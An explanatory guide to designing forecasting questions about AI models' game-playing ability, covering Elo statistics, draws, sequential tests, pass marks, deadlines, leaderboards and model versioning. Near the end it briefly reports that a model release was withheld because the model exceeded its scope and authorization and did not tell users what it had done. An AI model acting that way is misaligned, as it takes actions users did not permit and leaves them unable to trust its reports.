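Many questions about chess set the pass mark as a rating. Under the Elo system, a player with rating R who meets an opponent with rating Rₒ should score, on average,

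E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₒ − R)/400))

points per game, with 1 for a win and half for a draw. Equal players each expect 50%. A lead of 100 points is worth 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%.

A tester can rate a model by playing it against programs with known ratings. *LLM CHESS* holds the programs' ratings fixed and finds the rating at which the model's expected total of points equals its actual total. For example, if a model scores 18 points in 30 games (60%) against a program rated 750, its estimated rating is 750 + 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 820.

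The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of E(1 − E) × (ln 10/400)² over all the games, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated rating. In this example, the interval is 820 ± 127, or about 693 to 947. After 30 games, the tester can't be confident that the model is better than the program it outscored. A margin of ±50 points would take about 185 games against opponents of equal strength.

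The term E(1 − E) is largest when the players are equal. Against an opponent 400 points weaker, it is 0.083 instead of 0.25, so 30 such games measure the model's rating about as precisely as ten games against an equal opponent. The formula also assumes that the programs' ratings are exact. If every program on the ladder were 100 points weaker than its label, the model's rating would be 100 points too high, and the interval wouldn't account for the error.

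Game Arena has the models play one another and estimates all their ratings together, using a related method, the Bradley–Terry model. In the first chess tournament, with 40 games for each pair, most ratings had a margin of error of roughly 100 points either way. Gemini 3 Pro's rating was 1325, with an interval of 1217 to 1428. A question about whether its rating would reach 1400 would have resolved No, even though the results were consistent with a true rating of 1400.

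Part of that margin comes from fixing DeepSeek V3.2 at 0, because uncertainty about its strength then widened every other model's interval. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with 39 models, in which the bottom model has its own interval, from −111 to 78. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, is at 1648, with an interval of 1608 to 1687. Models played an average of about 450 chess games each, compared with 400 in the earlier tournament, so the extra games explain very little of the narrower margin.

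The older models' ratings also fell in the table with the new zero point. Gemini 3 Flash went from 1297 to 1215 and o3 from 1009 to 931, although a different pool and a different bottom model could account for both changes. With a pass mark of 1250, a question about Gemini 3 Flash would have resolved Yes using one table and No using the other. For its combined leaderboard across ten games, the project now keeps the average rating of 15 unchanged models fixed, so adding new models doesn't shift the scale. An author who wants to use a rating from a pool should look for a rule like this.

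A single rating also assumes that strength is consistent across opponents. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three can end up with the same rating, and the formula will then predict 50% for matches that are one-sided. In that case, a pass mark against one named opponent is clearer than a rating.

### Draws and repeated games

Draws can hide how rarely a model wins. The binomial formula above also doesn't apply to scores that include half points, because it assumes that each game has only two outcomes.

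Frequent draws also make extreme scores less likely. Suppose the pass mark is 60%, or 12 points in 20 games. If a model is exactly as strong as its opponent and no game is drawn, it reaches the mark about 25% of the time. If 60% of the games are drawn, it does so only about 11% of the time. The same mark can therefore be much easier to reach by luck in a game with few draws than in one with many. Plomecka and colleagues count a tie as half a win and half a loss and don't estimate separately how often ties happen. This is simple, but it makes the usual margin of error too wide for a game with many draws.

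Repetition is a more serious problem, because 20 similar games can provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones. Language models often give similar replies to the same prompt, especially at a low temperature, a setting that controls how much their replies vary. LLM CHESS ran most of its models at a temperature of 0.3. If the opponent also plays the same way each time, the second game may be a copy of the first.

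Suppose the 20 games are five different games, each played four times with the same result. To pass, a model then needs all five to be clean, because four would give it only 16 clean games. A model with a true rate of 70% would pass 17% of the time instead of 4%, and one with a true rate of 95% would pass 77% of the time instead of 92%. The test would be worse at telling the two models apart, and readers couldn't detect the problem from the final score alone.

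The Numbers Game question largely avoids this because the author draws new random numbers in every game. Even a model that always gives the same reply to the same total will face different totals, so its results will still be independent. In chess against a fixed program, such a model could repeat the same game unless the games start from different openings. The criteria should state the number of games and how many different starting positions or random seeds the test will include.

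### Stopping early

A tester who can decide when to stop can change the result even if every game is played fairly. Suppose that, to save time, the author plays ten games, stops with a Yes if at least nine are clean, and otherwise plays ten more and applies the mark of 18 to all 20. A model with a true rate of 80% clean games now passes 41% of the time instead of 21%, because it has two chances.

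Testers can always safely stop once the remaining games can't change the answer. With a pass mark of 18 out of 20, the third game with a mistake settles the question as No, and the eighteenth clean game settles it as Yes. A player that moves at random would reach its third such mistaken game after about four games on average.

Testers can play even fewer games if they use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Developers of chess programs such as Stockfish use it to decide whether a change has made the program stronger. The tester chooses two levels of ability, one that should fail and one that should pass. After each game, the tester calculates how much more likely the results so far would be at the second level than at the first.

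For the Numbers Game, the two levels could be true clean-game rates of 80% and 95%. A clean game is 0.95/0.80 = 1.19 times as likely at the higher rate, and a game with a mistake is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 times as likely. The tester multiplies the ratios for all the games played so far, and stops with a Yes when the product reaches 19 or a No when it falls to 1/19. Each kind of error then happens about 5% of the time.

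An author can turn this into a simple points system. A clean game adds 1 point and a game with a mistake subtracts 8. The question resolves Yes at +18 and No at −17. Eighteen clean games in a row would resolve it Yes, and three games with mistakes among the first ten would resolve it No.

The test takes about 30 games on average for a model with a true rate of 95% and about 25 for one with a true rate of 80%. A fixed-length test would need about 50 games and a pass mark of 45 to have an equally low error rate. But if a model's true rate is between these two levels, the test can take much longer, and the model may either pass or fail. The criteria therefore need a maximum number of games, such as 100, and a rule for deciding the result if the test reaches it.

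### Choosing which games to play next

When a question depends on a ranking of many models, the tester can also save games by choosing which models to pair. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) calls this active evaluation. In each round, a method chooses a task and two players, receives their scores and produces a new ranking. The researchers judge the method by the average distance between its rankings and the true one over all rounds, so methods that get close early do better.

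Elo was consistently reliable in the experiments, though a newer method called Soft Condorcet Optimization did clearly better on data from Atari games. The basic Elo method in this comparison picked its tasks and players at random, so its good results show that Elo is a sound way to turn game results into a ranking, but they are not evidence that a tester needs a clever way to choose the games.

Plomecka and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. Their software starts with a target number of matches for each pair of models, which in most games is 20 with each model going first. It regularly refits the ratings and estimates, as a confidence level, how clear it is which model is stronger. The target stays the same up to 95% confidence, then falls to 78% of the original at 98%, 48% at 99% and zero at 100%. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again.

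Across ten games and 39 models, the software scheduled 147,015 matches, 61.7% fewer than the full schedule of 384,200. Pairs within 40 rating points played almost all of their allotted matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%. The researchers put the total cost at $1.44 million, compared with $3.81 million for the full schedule.

The saving would have been smaller if the full schedule had included fewer games. The researchers chose that schedule for practical reasons rather than by calculating how many games they needed. In two team games, the software also counted each match as four results, which overstated the certainty of its findings for those games, but the saving across the other eight games is still 61.9%.

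To check whether the ranking stayed accurate with fewer games, the researchers used chess, where they had a complete earlier tournament of 6,120 games between 18 models. Using only 1,462 of those games, the software found the same top five every time. When the same number of games was spread evenly over all the pairs, the top five matched in 55% of runs. The researchers had no complete tournament to check against for the other nine types of game.

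For a question about a coming model, the most relevant test is one in which each model was removed and then added back as if it were new. With about a quarter of the usual games, the model's rank differed from its rank on the full data by an average of 1.3 places, compared with 2.7 places when the same number of games was spread evenly. An average error of 1.3 places is good enough for a question about whether the model will reach the top ten, but could easily give the wrong answer about whether it will come first.

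### Where to put the pass mark

A pass mark is easier to interpret when readers can compare it with a familiar baseline, and chance is the easiest baseline to calculate. In the Numbers Game, a random mover reaches ten clean games out of 20 only about 3% or 4% of the time, depending on who goes first, while a model with a true clean-game rate of 70% does so 98% of the time. A mark of ten would therefore be enough to show that a model is "at least a tiny bit strategic". To reach a mark of 18, a model would have to avoid simple mistakes nearly always, which is a higher standard than the one in the question's title.

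Before posting the question, the author should test the current best model with the same prompt and harness to show how much progress a Yes would require. The author should publish the number of clean games instead of describing them as rare. If a model played two clean games out of 20, the interval for its rate of clean games would be about 3% to 30%, so the author couldn't even conclude that it was worse than a player that moves at random.

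The current record can also be a lucky score. If ten models each have a true rate of 80% and play 20 games, the chance that at least one gets 18 or more is about 90%. The author should therefore retest the leading model in new games before using its score as the pass mark.

If the question is whether the new model will beat the old one over 20 games each, chance affects both scores. A model with a true clean-game rate of 90% gets more clean games than one with a rate of 80% only about 75% of the time. The criteria also have to specify how a tie resolves.

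Human scores are another useful comparison. Nobody seems to have published any for the Numbers Game, but an adult who has noticed that leaving 20 or more is dangerous should rarely make an unforced mistake, so human scores would probably be close to 100%.

If no human scores exist, an ordinary game-playing program can at least show that a game's levels can be completed. In the GVGAI-LLM experiment, a program that had won an international competition completed 56% of its attempts at Boulderdash, so the levels were possible even though the language models scored zero. But the same program solved none of the box-pushing puzzles made by human designers, while DeepSeek-R3.2 solved 24% of them. If a question's author had used the program's score on those puzzles as the pass mark, the mark would have been zero and every model would have passed.

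## Choosing the form of the question, the deadline and the source of the answer

An author who has chosen the game, the harness, the opponent and the pass mark still has to decide what to ask forecasters. With the same setup, the author could ask whether a particular model will pass, when any model will first pass, or what the exact score will be.

| Form | Example | What the forecast shows | Main weakness |
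|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No about a named model | Will GPT-5 play at least 18 clean games out of 20? | The chance for one model at one pass mark | The company may never release a model by that name |
| Yes or No by a date | Will any language model finish a Pokémon game by the end of 2025? | The chance that somebody succeeds in time | Success a day late counts as No |
| A date | When will Claude finish its first Pokémon game? | A spread of probability over dates | The range of dates may end too early |
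| A score | What will the highest score be on 1 January? | A spread of probability over scores | It needs a measure that comes as a number |
| Several models at once | Will another model finish before Claude? | How the models compare | The models may not play under the same conditions |

### When would Claude finish a Pokémon game?

Claude Plays Pokemon is a livestream in which Anthropic's Claude models try to complete Pokémon Red, a children's role-playing game from the 1990s. The Metaculus question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened in March 2025 with "after 31 December 2025" as its latest possible answer. A stored copy from that July shows a median forecast of 13 July 2025 and only a 4.9% probability of a date after 31 December. By October, the Metaculus median was after the end of the year.

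Claude Opus 4.7 completed the game in May 2026, according to *A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* (2026), so the right answer was "after 31 December 2025". On a Yes-or-No question about 2025, a forecaster who shared the July view would have put 95% on Yes and received a Brier penalty of 0.90. Only five people had forecast by then, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Early progress was a poor guide to when a model would finish the game. Claude Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach one office building and then spent about 50,000 steps inside it. Opus 4.6 reached the last big obstacle, a cave with boulder puzzles, after about 30,000 steps and was stuck there for months. A forecaster who extrapolated from those first 30,000 steps would have expected Opus 4.6 to finish very soon.

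A commenter on the post blamed the 2025 forecast partly on their own regular progress reports to the other forecasters. The commenter thought the forecasters had done much better on a follow-up question for 2026, for which they had mostly expected May or June since February.

Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* allowed small general improvements to the harness during a run but no help with a specific obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but commenters on the question's page argued that the run shouldn't count because the developer had let Gemini call a second copy of itself, with a prompt written for boulder puzzles, during the game. The question's creator was willing to count a second run if it got no further help.

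Manifold's *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* resolved Yes on 12 June 2025, eleven months before Claude finished. A question that compares models in this way doesn't need a finishing date. However, Gemini's early run used a stronger harness than Claude's, so their finishing order is weak evidence about which model was better.

### Montezuma's Revenge, by date and by score

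Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game in which the player explores a maze of dangerous rooms. Points are rare, so the game is hard for a program to learn by trial and error. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gives the AI less than 30 minutes to learn it, and forecasters have until 2035 to answer.

The median forecast was 27 July 2025 in a copy of the Metaculus page from December 2024, and 29 April 2026 in a later copy. In the December copy, a quarter of the probability was on dates before 4 August 2024, which had already passed. Many forecasters had probably entered a forecast years earlier and never updated it, though some may have thought that an unreported system had already succeeded. When a question stays open for 14 years, its author should expect old forecasts to accumulate, and readers should check how recently people have updated them.

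Two related questions asked for a score instead. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was about 81,000 points for January 2022. The median on Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) was 1.08 million for February 2023. Both excluded programs with built-in knowledge of the game, and both resolved to 43,791.

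The best eligible score had not changed between the two dates. On both questions, the forecasters scored better than a uniform distribution over the whole range would have, because they had kept some probability near the bottom, although their medians were far off.

Numerical questions about AI seem to be harder to forecast than most numerical questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* covers questions about benchmarks, computing power, publications and economic indicators. The forecasts had an average log score of 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical-range questions on Metaculus (higher is better). About 70% of the forecasts still scored better than spreading probability evenly across the range.

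### Why several pass marks tell more than one

A single pass mark can become too easy before the question closes, because scores can jump as much as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's puzzle games. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* described how an enthusiast had Astra play through Portal, a 3D puzzle game, with the game paused while the model thought. Forecasters on Metaculus had earlier given a median of 2029 for an AI winning the sequel, Portal 2, on its first run. That task is different and possibly harder, but a question about the original Portal with a 2029 deadline would have become pointless within a few years.

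Scores can also stay flat, as they did for Montezuma's Revenge. An author who doesn't know which will happen can use a ladder, a set of questions that differ only in their pass mark.

A ladder also shows disagreements that a single mark hides. The table compares two imaginary forecasters on the Numbers Game. Ana has the mixed beliefs from the earlier worked example (50% on a true rate of 95% clean games, 30% on 80%, and 20% on a random mover). Ben is sure the true rate is about 87%.

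| Clean games needed out of 20 | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | Over 99% |
| 14 | 77% | 99% |
| 18 | 52% | 52% |
| 20 | 18% | 7% |

Ana and Ben seem to agree when the only pass mark is 18. Their forecasts for a mark of 10 show that Ana thinks the model might have no strategy, and those for a mark of 20 show that she also gives it a better chance of a perfect score than Ben does. All four questions use the same 20 games, so resolving the ladder requires no extra games.

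The marks should range from roughly the current record to a nearly perfect score, and be far enough apart to separate different levels of ability. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, made an easy and a hard prediction in each of five areas, giving each easy task an 80% chance and each hard one 20%. According to its review that August, AI had met the easy standard for games, playing Pokémon or something similar at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, but not the hard one, matching a top player with 50 hours' experience at the card game Slay the Spire 2. The review also found that the two video-making tasks had been too close together in difficulty.

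The result for Pokémon was unclear because the January prediction did not specify whether to measure time or computation. Opus 4.7 took months to finish the game, so somebody who timed it with a clock could reasonably have scored it as a failure. A later Claude model, Fable, finished a remake in about 50 hours, which the author thought was not far from a child's time. But the author argued that the fairest comparison was the amount of computation that a child's brain and the model each used.

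### What a probability of Yes contains

A forecast can be low because people doubt the model's ability, or because they doubt that anybody will test it. Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess by EOY 2028?*, created by the user Bayesian, is an example. The grandmaster must have a FIDE rating of at least 2700 and be trying to win. Very few people are rated that highly, and one of them would have to agree to a serious game.

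The probability of Yes has three parts:

P(Yes) = P(released in time) × P(tested, if released) × P(passed, if tested)

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 95% chance that a company will release a serious contender early enough, a 40% chance that a suitable grandmaster will then play it, and a 61% chance that the model will win if they do. Her forecast is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.61, or about 23%. Ben puts the same three chances at 95%, 95% and 26%, so his forecast is also about 23%. If the question resolves No because no grandmaster played, Ana and Ben will get the same score, although nobody will have learned anything about the model.

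The number of games matters too. A commenter on Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess by 2028?*, an older question by the user MP, noted that a model only has to win once, so a 1% chance of winning each game becomes about 63% over a hundred games. Another commenter asked why a grandmaster would spend time on thousands of games against a language model unless its developer had promoted it as good at chess.

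A conditional question removes the doubt about testing:

> If a player with a FIDE rating of at least 2700 plays a public game against a general-purpose language model, with at least 15 minutes per side, by 31 December 2028, will the model win the first such game? If no such game takes place, the resolver will annul the question.

Ana should answer this question with 61% and Ben with 26%. The author can write a separate question on whether the game will take place, and multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that the game takes place and the model wins. On Manifold, the author should first ask the moderators whether they would annul the original question if the game does not take place.

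Ana's 61% is higher than her estimate of how often the model would win if a grandmaster had to play it, because grandmasters and sponsors will be more interested in a strong model than a weak one. Suppose she gives the new model an even chance of being strong (with an 80% chance of winning) or weak (5%), and thinks a game is 60% likely if it's strong and 20% likely if it's weak. A game then takes place 40% of the time, and the model wins 61% of those games. If the grandmaster had to play in every case, the model would win only about 43% of the time. A forecaster can correct for this, but a reader who takes the 61% as a measure of ability will overestimate the model.

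The terms of the game could change the answer as much as the model's strength. Bayesian's question leaves the format open and allows the grandmaster to play blindfold. Within three days in June 2025, the page gained eleven AI-written summaries of the creator's clarifications, and it describes these summaries as not binding. They report that the creator was inclined to allow software that restricts the model to legal moves, and was considering a time limit after a commenter worried about a model with unlimited time to search. A stored copy of the page from that October shows 55%, but anyone who traded before the clarifications was forecasting a less definite event.

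MP's question had similar problems. MP rewrote it in March 2023, offered refunds to anyone who felt betrayed, and promised not to bet on it. The question sets no time control, and MP intends to ignore "fun games" at their own discretion. One trader thought a language model could already win an occasional extremely fast game. Another then timed GPT-4o at 2 to 4 seconds a move and concluded that it would run out of time after about six moves. A minimum of 15 minutes per side would have settled this dispute by excluding such fast games.

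### Setting the deadline

The titles of the two grandmaster questions differ only by the abbreviation "EOY" (end of year). "By 2028" could mean before 2028 begins or before it ends, so an author should give a full date, a time and a time zone.

A question about an unreleased model needs two deadlines, one for the release and one for the test. If the only deadline is 31 December and the company releases the model on the 30th, the resolver has a day to get access and play the games. A better rule would be: "The company must release the model by 31 December 2027. The resolver will test it within 30 days of release. If there is no release by that date, the resolver will annul the question." Forecasters then don't need to guess how late in the year the release will be. If the author wants forecasts to include the chance of a delay, the question should resolve No if the company misses the release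 deadline, and the title should include that date.

Other events can end a test early. In Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?*, forecasters bet on milestones such as reaching a town before step 55,000. If the developer reset the game, every remaining milestone resolved No. But a reset can be unrelated to how well the model is playing. For example, the developer reset Opus 4.5's run after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Under this rule, every milestone Opus 4.5 had not yet reached would have resolved No because a better model came out. It would be fairer to annul milestones that the model still had time to reach.

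An author who is unsure which deadline to choose can use several. Manifold's *When will a Claude model think faster than its Pokemon character* has six. In a copy stored in March 2026, traders gave a 9% chance to January 2027 or earlier, 28% to June 2027 or earlier, and 63% to January 2029 or earlier. This implies a 19% chance between the January and June 2027 deadlines, and 37% for later than January 2029 or never.

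### Where the answer will come from

A question that relies on its author's own test can specify the exact game, prompt and pass mark. But it depends on somebody running the test, and the Numbers Game question still has no published result. Such a question also needs rules for who may run the test and how.

A public event produces an answer without any work by the question writer, but the organiser chooses the models, the rules and the number of games. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that o3 finished first and won three of the five biggest pots. Such a result can depend on a few large hands. A question about "the next tournament" also needs a rule for how it resolves if nobody holds one.

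A prize gives other people a reason to attempt the test. The programmer vjeux offers $10,000 for an AI that can beat Gambonanza, a turn-based game inspired by chess, without prior knowledge of it. vjeux won the game in about two hours on a first, casual attempt. The AI must work from the pixels on the screen and use only mouse inputs, without human help once the game starts. It may write code and search the internet, but it may not look up strategies specific to the game. Entrants must submit a picture of the win screen, the full conversation, a record of the run, and the prompts and code.

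These are good requirements for evidence, and a forecaster could check most of them. But the prize would still be an awkward source for a forecasting question:

- There is no expiry date, so the question needs its own deadline.
- vjeux may switch to a similar game if Gambonanza's rules and strategies get into training data. The question has to specify whether a win at the new game counts.
- vjeux alone decides whether an entry follows the rules, and warns that they may be unable to pay many years from now. The criteria should therefore depend on vjeux accepting an entry, whether or not the money arrives.
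- The rules don't limit how many times somebody may try or require them to report failures, so a Yes could come from one lucky run.

The prize therefore suits a best-effort question. A question about how reliably one model wins would still require its author to run a fixed number of games.

### When a leaderboard changes

A standing leaderboard is cheap and public, and its owner usually tests new models without being asked. The question has to identify the exact figure to read. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) does this well for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 academic questions. It specifies the dashboard, the table, the column header to click and the time to check, about 5 p.m. Eastern Time.

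A benchmark's owner can still change the test. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, published in December 2025, gives models 100 positions and asks for the single best move in each. The best frontier model scored under 40% at release. In October 2026, an outside auditor, Generality Labs, approved the benchmark but found several problems. Some Claude models often used up their token budgets (limits on how much text they could write) without submitting a move. Budgets had also varied within a single recorded version, so a question that named only the version would not have specified the budget.

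Epoch released version 2.0.0 on 14 October with a new scaffold, or harness. The scaffold gives the model a tool for submitting its move and prompts it to continue if a reply gets cut off. If the budget runs out, the scaffold prompts it to answer immediately at the lowest reasoning effort. The new version also grades replies by exact comparison with the answer key instead of using a language model as the judge. A model that often failed to answer under the old system could score higher under the new one without getting better at chess.

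Epoch re-ran every model it could and removed the version 1 scores from the page. It describes the two sets of scores as "broadly similar but not exactly comparable". Most readers can ignore the difference, but it matters for a question about whether a model has reached 60% if the model scored 59% in one version and 61% in the other. Naming version 2.0.0 exactly in the question would also have caused trouble, because Epoch had results from version 2.0.1 two days later.

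A question based on this page could include these fallback clauses:

> The resolver will use the model's score on Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles page at 17:00 UTC on 30 June 2027, under the latest version numbered 2.x. If the page no longer shows version 2 scores, the resolver will use the most recent archived copy that does. If Epoch never published a version 2 score for the model, the resolver will run the public version 2.0.1 code once, with a budget of 1,000,000 output tokens and the model's highest reasoning effort. If the company has withdrawn the model by then, the resolver will annul the question. Corrections Epoch makes after 30 June will not change the answer.

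Anyone can run the code because Epoch made the benchmark open source after the audit. If the question compares models, it also needs a rule for ties, which are likely when every score is a whole number out of 100. If the page lists a model at several effort levels, the criteria should name one or take the highest.

Human scores on the same page would be an unreliable pass mark, because each player tried only a few puzzles and those were harder than the full set. Epoch gave five chess players 20 puzzles each, and the best two both got 75%. A score of 15 out of 20 has a Wilson interval of about 53% to 89%. AI models averaged 5.4 points lower on the sampled puzzles than on all 100, so a model that scores 75% on the full set has probably done slightly worse than those two players.

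### How often questions go wrong

Even an experienced platform like Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their system uses language models to write questions from news articles and company reports, and other language models to check them. It drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499.

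An expert forecaster resolved 100 of these by hand, chosen at random, and found that three needed to be annulled. The researchers estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% from this, with an interval of 1.1% to 8.4%, and conclude that their system does better than Metaculus. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the interval includes 8% and the two sets of questions cover different subjects and lengths of time. Other experts judged 149 of the questions before the outcomes were known and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

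All three annulments happened because the data never appeared. A US government shutdown stopped one source from collecting it, and the sources named in the criteria for the other two didn't publish the figure. An author who relies on a leaderboard should therefore check whether its owner has tested similar models, and how soon after their release. The study has no category for games, so its rates may not apply to questions that need someone to run an experiment.

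The automated resolver annulled only five of the 1,499 questions for having no answer, and it missed two of the three such questions in the checked sample. Bosse and colleagues estimate that it resolved about 4.9% of questions wrongly. Careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes a question, just under the 15 minutes that Metaculus normally allows its administrators.

The platforms' rules for writers deal with some of these problems. Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells authors to put lengthy details in the fine print, but to make sure the title doesn't mislead readers about how the question could resolve. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. The headline "Beat a super grandmaster" would fail this check if the criteria counted a win against a blindfolded grandmaster. *Best practices for question writing*,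 a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "trivial pathways" as a common failure. A win in a game with one second on each clock would be an example.

Ordinary words can be as ambiguous as technical ones. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured animal product. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter. "Plays well" and "beats" could cause a similar dispute in a question about games.

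Precise questions can still be hard to forecast. Carlini made an online quiz in which people gave the probability that GPT-4 could do each of 28 tasks. GPT-4 already existed and Carlini had its answers, so nobody had to allow for a late release or a missing test. The quiz scored people by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69.

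| Task for GPT-4 | Average log loss | Probability on the correct outcome that gives this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best move in tic-tac-toe | 2.219 | 11% |
| Find the best move in chess | 1.393 | 25% |
| Tic-tac-toe game | 0.834 | 43% |
| Always answering 50% | 0.69 | 50% |

On 26 of the 28 tasks, including all three about games, people did worse on average than if they had left every answer at 50%. These figures don't show that most people guessed wrong, because a few very confident wrong answers can raise the average loss a lot. Somebody who puts 0.1% on the correct outcome gets a loss of 6.9. Carlini also invited readers to send in questions that revealed surprising strengths or weaknesses, and a quiz built around surprises will be harder than a random set of tasks. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the quiz is still a good reason for an author to publish the current model's results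 with the question.

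## Running the test and settling the answer after release

When the model comes out, the resolver has to test it and declare an answer. Good criteria make much of this routine, but the resolver still has to work out which model the question refers to, and some games will probably go wrong in ways the question's author didn't expect.

### Which model counts

"GPT-5" can mean a product, a family of models or one particular version. If other people must be able to repeat the test, the best choice is a snapshot, a dated version that the developer promises not to change. The first GPT-5 snapshot for developers is gpt-5-2025-08-07.

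A model name without a date can refer to different models at different times. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company as explaining in 2023 that the name gpt-4 pointed to the latest version, but each dated version would stay the same.

OpenAI's *Changelog*, its list of updates for developers, includes four announcements about chat-latest between 5 May and 6 August 2026. That name points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI regularly changes which one. If a tester used it for ten games on 5 August and ten more on 7 August, the score would probably combine results from two versions. The name gpt-5.6 is also easy to misread, because it points to only one of the three GPT-5.6 models, GPT-5.6 Sol.

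A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told developers that some results might improve. Scores for Tetris played from screenshots before the fix might not be comparable with later ones. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the model itself, so a game that ran out of time in January might have finished within the limit after the change.

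Some models have no snapshot. In *Feature Request*, a user asks OpenAI for a dated version of GPT-5's non-reasoning chat model, so that its behaviour won't change after researchers publish their results. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is withdrawing, shows that gpt-5-chat-latest shut down on 23 July 2026. Anyone who tested GPT-5 under that name and didn't keep the replies now has very little evidence for their results.

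ChatGPT is even harder to specify exactly. OpenAI describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on how complex the conversation is, whether it needs tools, and whether the user has written something like "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on usage data. When a user reaches their usage limit, ChatGPT switches to smaller versions of the models.

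Fortune (2025) lists five versions of GPT-5 and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a fix for a confusing menu of models. For a forecasting question, a menu is better than a router because the question writer can name a specific model.

Suppose the fast model plays 70% of its games without an unforced mistake and the reasoning model plays 98%. With a pass mark of 18 clean games out of 20, the fast model has a 4% chance of passing and the reasoning model has a 99% chance. If the router picks one of the two at random for each game, the chance of passing is 36%. Forecasters therefore have to predict which model the router will use as well as how well each model will play.

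A question about what ordinary users will get may still require testing in ChatGPT. Its criteria should then name the subscription plan and the menu option, and the tester should play all the games on one day and stop before reaching the usage limit.

Reasoning settings change too. OpenAI offered GPT-5 Pro as a separate model, but its recommended replacement is GPT-5.6 Sol with a setting called "pro". If a question from 2025 excluded "Pro models", a resolver in 2026 couldn't be sure whether to allow that setting. GPT-5.6 also added a "max" level of reasoning effort and a trial feature that coordinates several agents. An author can't name future settings, but can specify "the highest level of reasoning effort, with any feature that combines several runs or copies of the model switched off".

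### Restricted releases and models that never appear

A release can take several days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September 2026, describes a planned release to a limited set of organisations that day, and to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that the model began to reach Business customers and Pro customers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans a day later. A question about whether OpenAI would release Astra "by 3 September" could reasonably have resolved either way.

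Polymarket's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?* handles this better. It requires access for the general public, counts an open beta or an open waiting list, and excludes closed betas and private access. Under that rule, the first day of Astra's release wouldn't have counted. Some models never become available to the general public. GPT-5.6 Cyber, for example, is available only to people OpenAI has separately approved, so a resolver without approval couldn't test it.

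The name can cause as much trouble as the date. Polymarket would have accepted a model called "ChatGPT-5o" as GPT-5, as well as a recognised successor to GPT-4 under another name. On Manifold, the question about A::B puzzles (in which a model rewrites strings of symbols) requires the name GPT-5 "or something very similar", and its author judges what counts as similar. The question resolves N/A if no such model comes out before 2030, or if GPT-5 has a code tool that nobody can switch off.

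A commenter on Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released incrementally as GPT4.x for different checkpoints* asked how the question would resolve if OpenAI used names such as GPT-5-Alpha and GPT-5-Beta. Another asked about versions that only safety evaluators could use.

GPT-6.1 is an example of why a model's full name matters. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

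The GPT-6.1 flagship never came out, but there was a GPT-6.1 Sol. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares its prices with those of the new Sol. A resolver could therefore handle the question "Will GPT-6.1 play chess at a rating of 2200?" in at least three ways: test GPT-6.1 Sol, annul the question because the flagship never came out, or test GPT-6.2 Astra as the flagship's replacement.

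If the criteria name GPT-6.1 Astra and include a release deadline, the resolver should wait for that deadline, since a company can still release a model it has shelved. GPT-6.2 Astra shouldn't count unless the criteria allow substitutes, because it came out nearly two months later and forecasters may have expected it to be better.

A resolver can also wait too long to run the test, because developers withdraw old models. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It announced in June 2026 that gpt-5-2025-08-07 would shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after release. An author who promised to test "GPT-5" and kept putting it off might find the model no longer available.

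The criteria for a future model could read:

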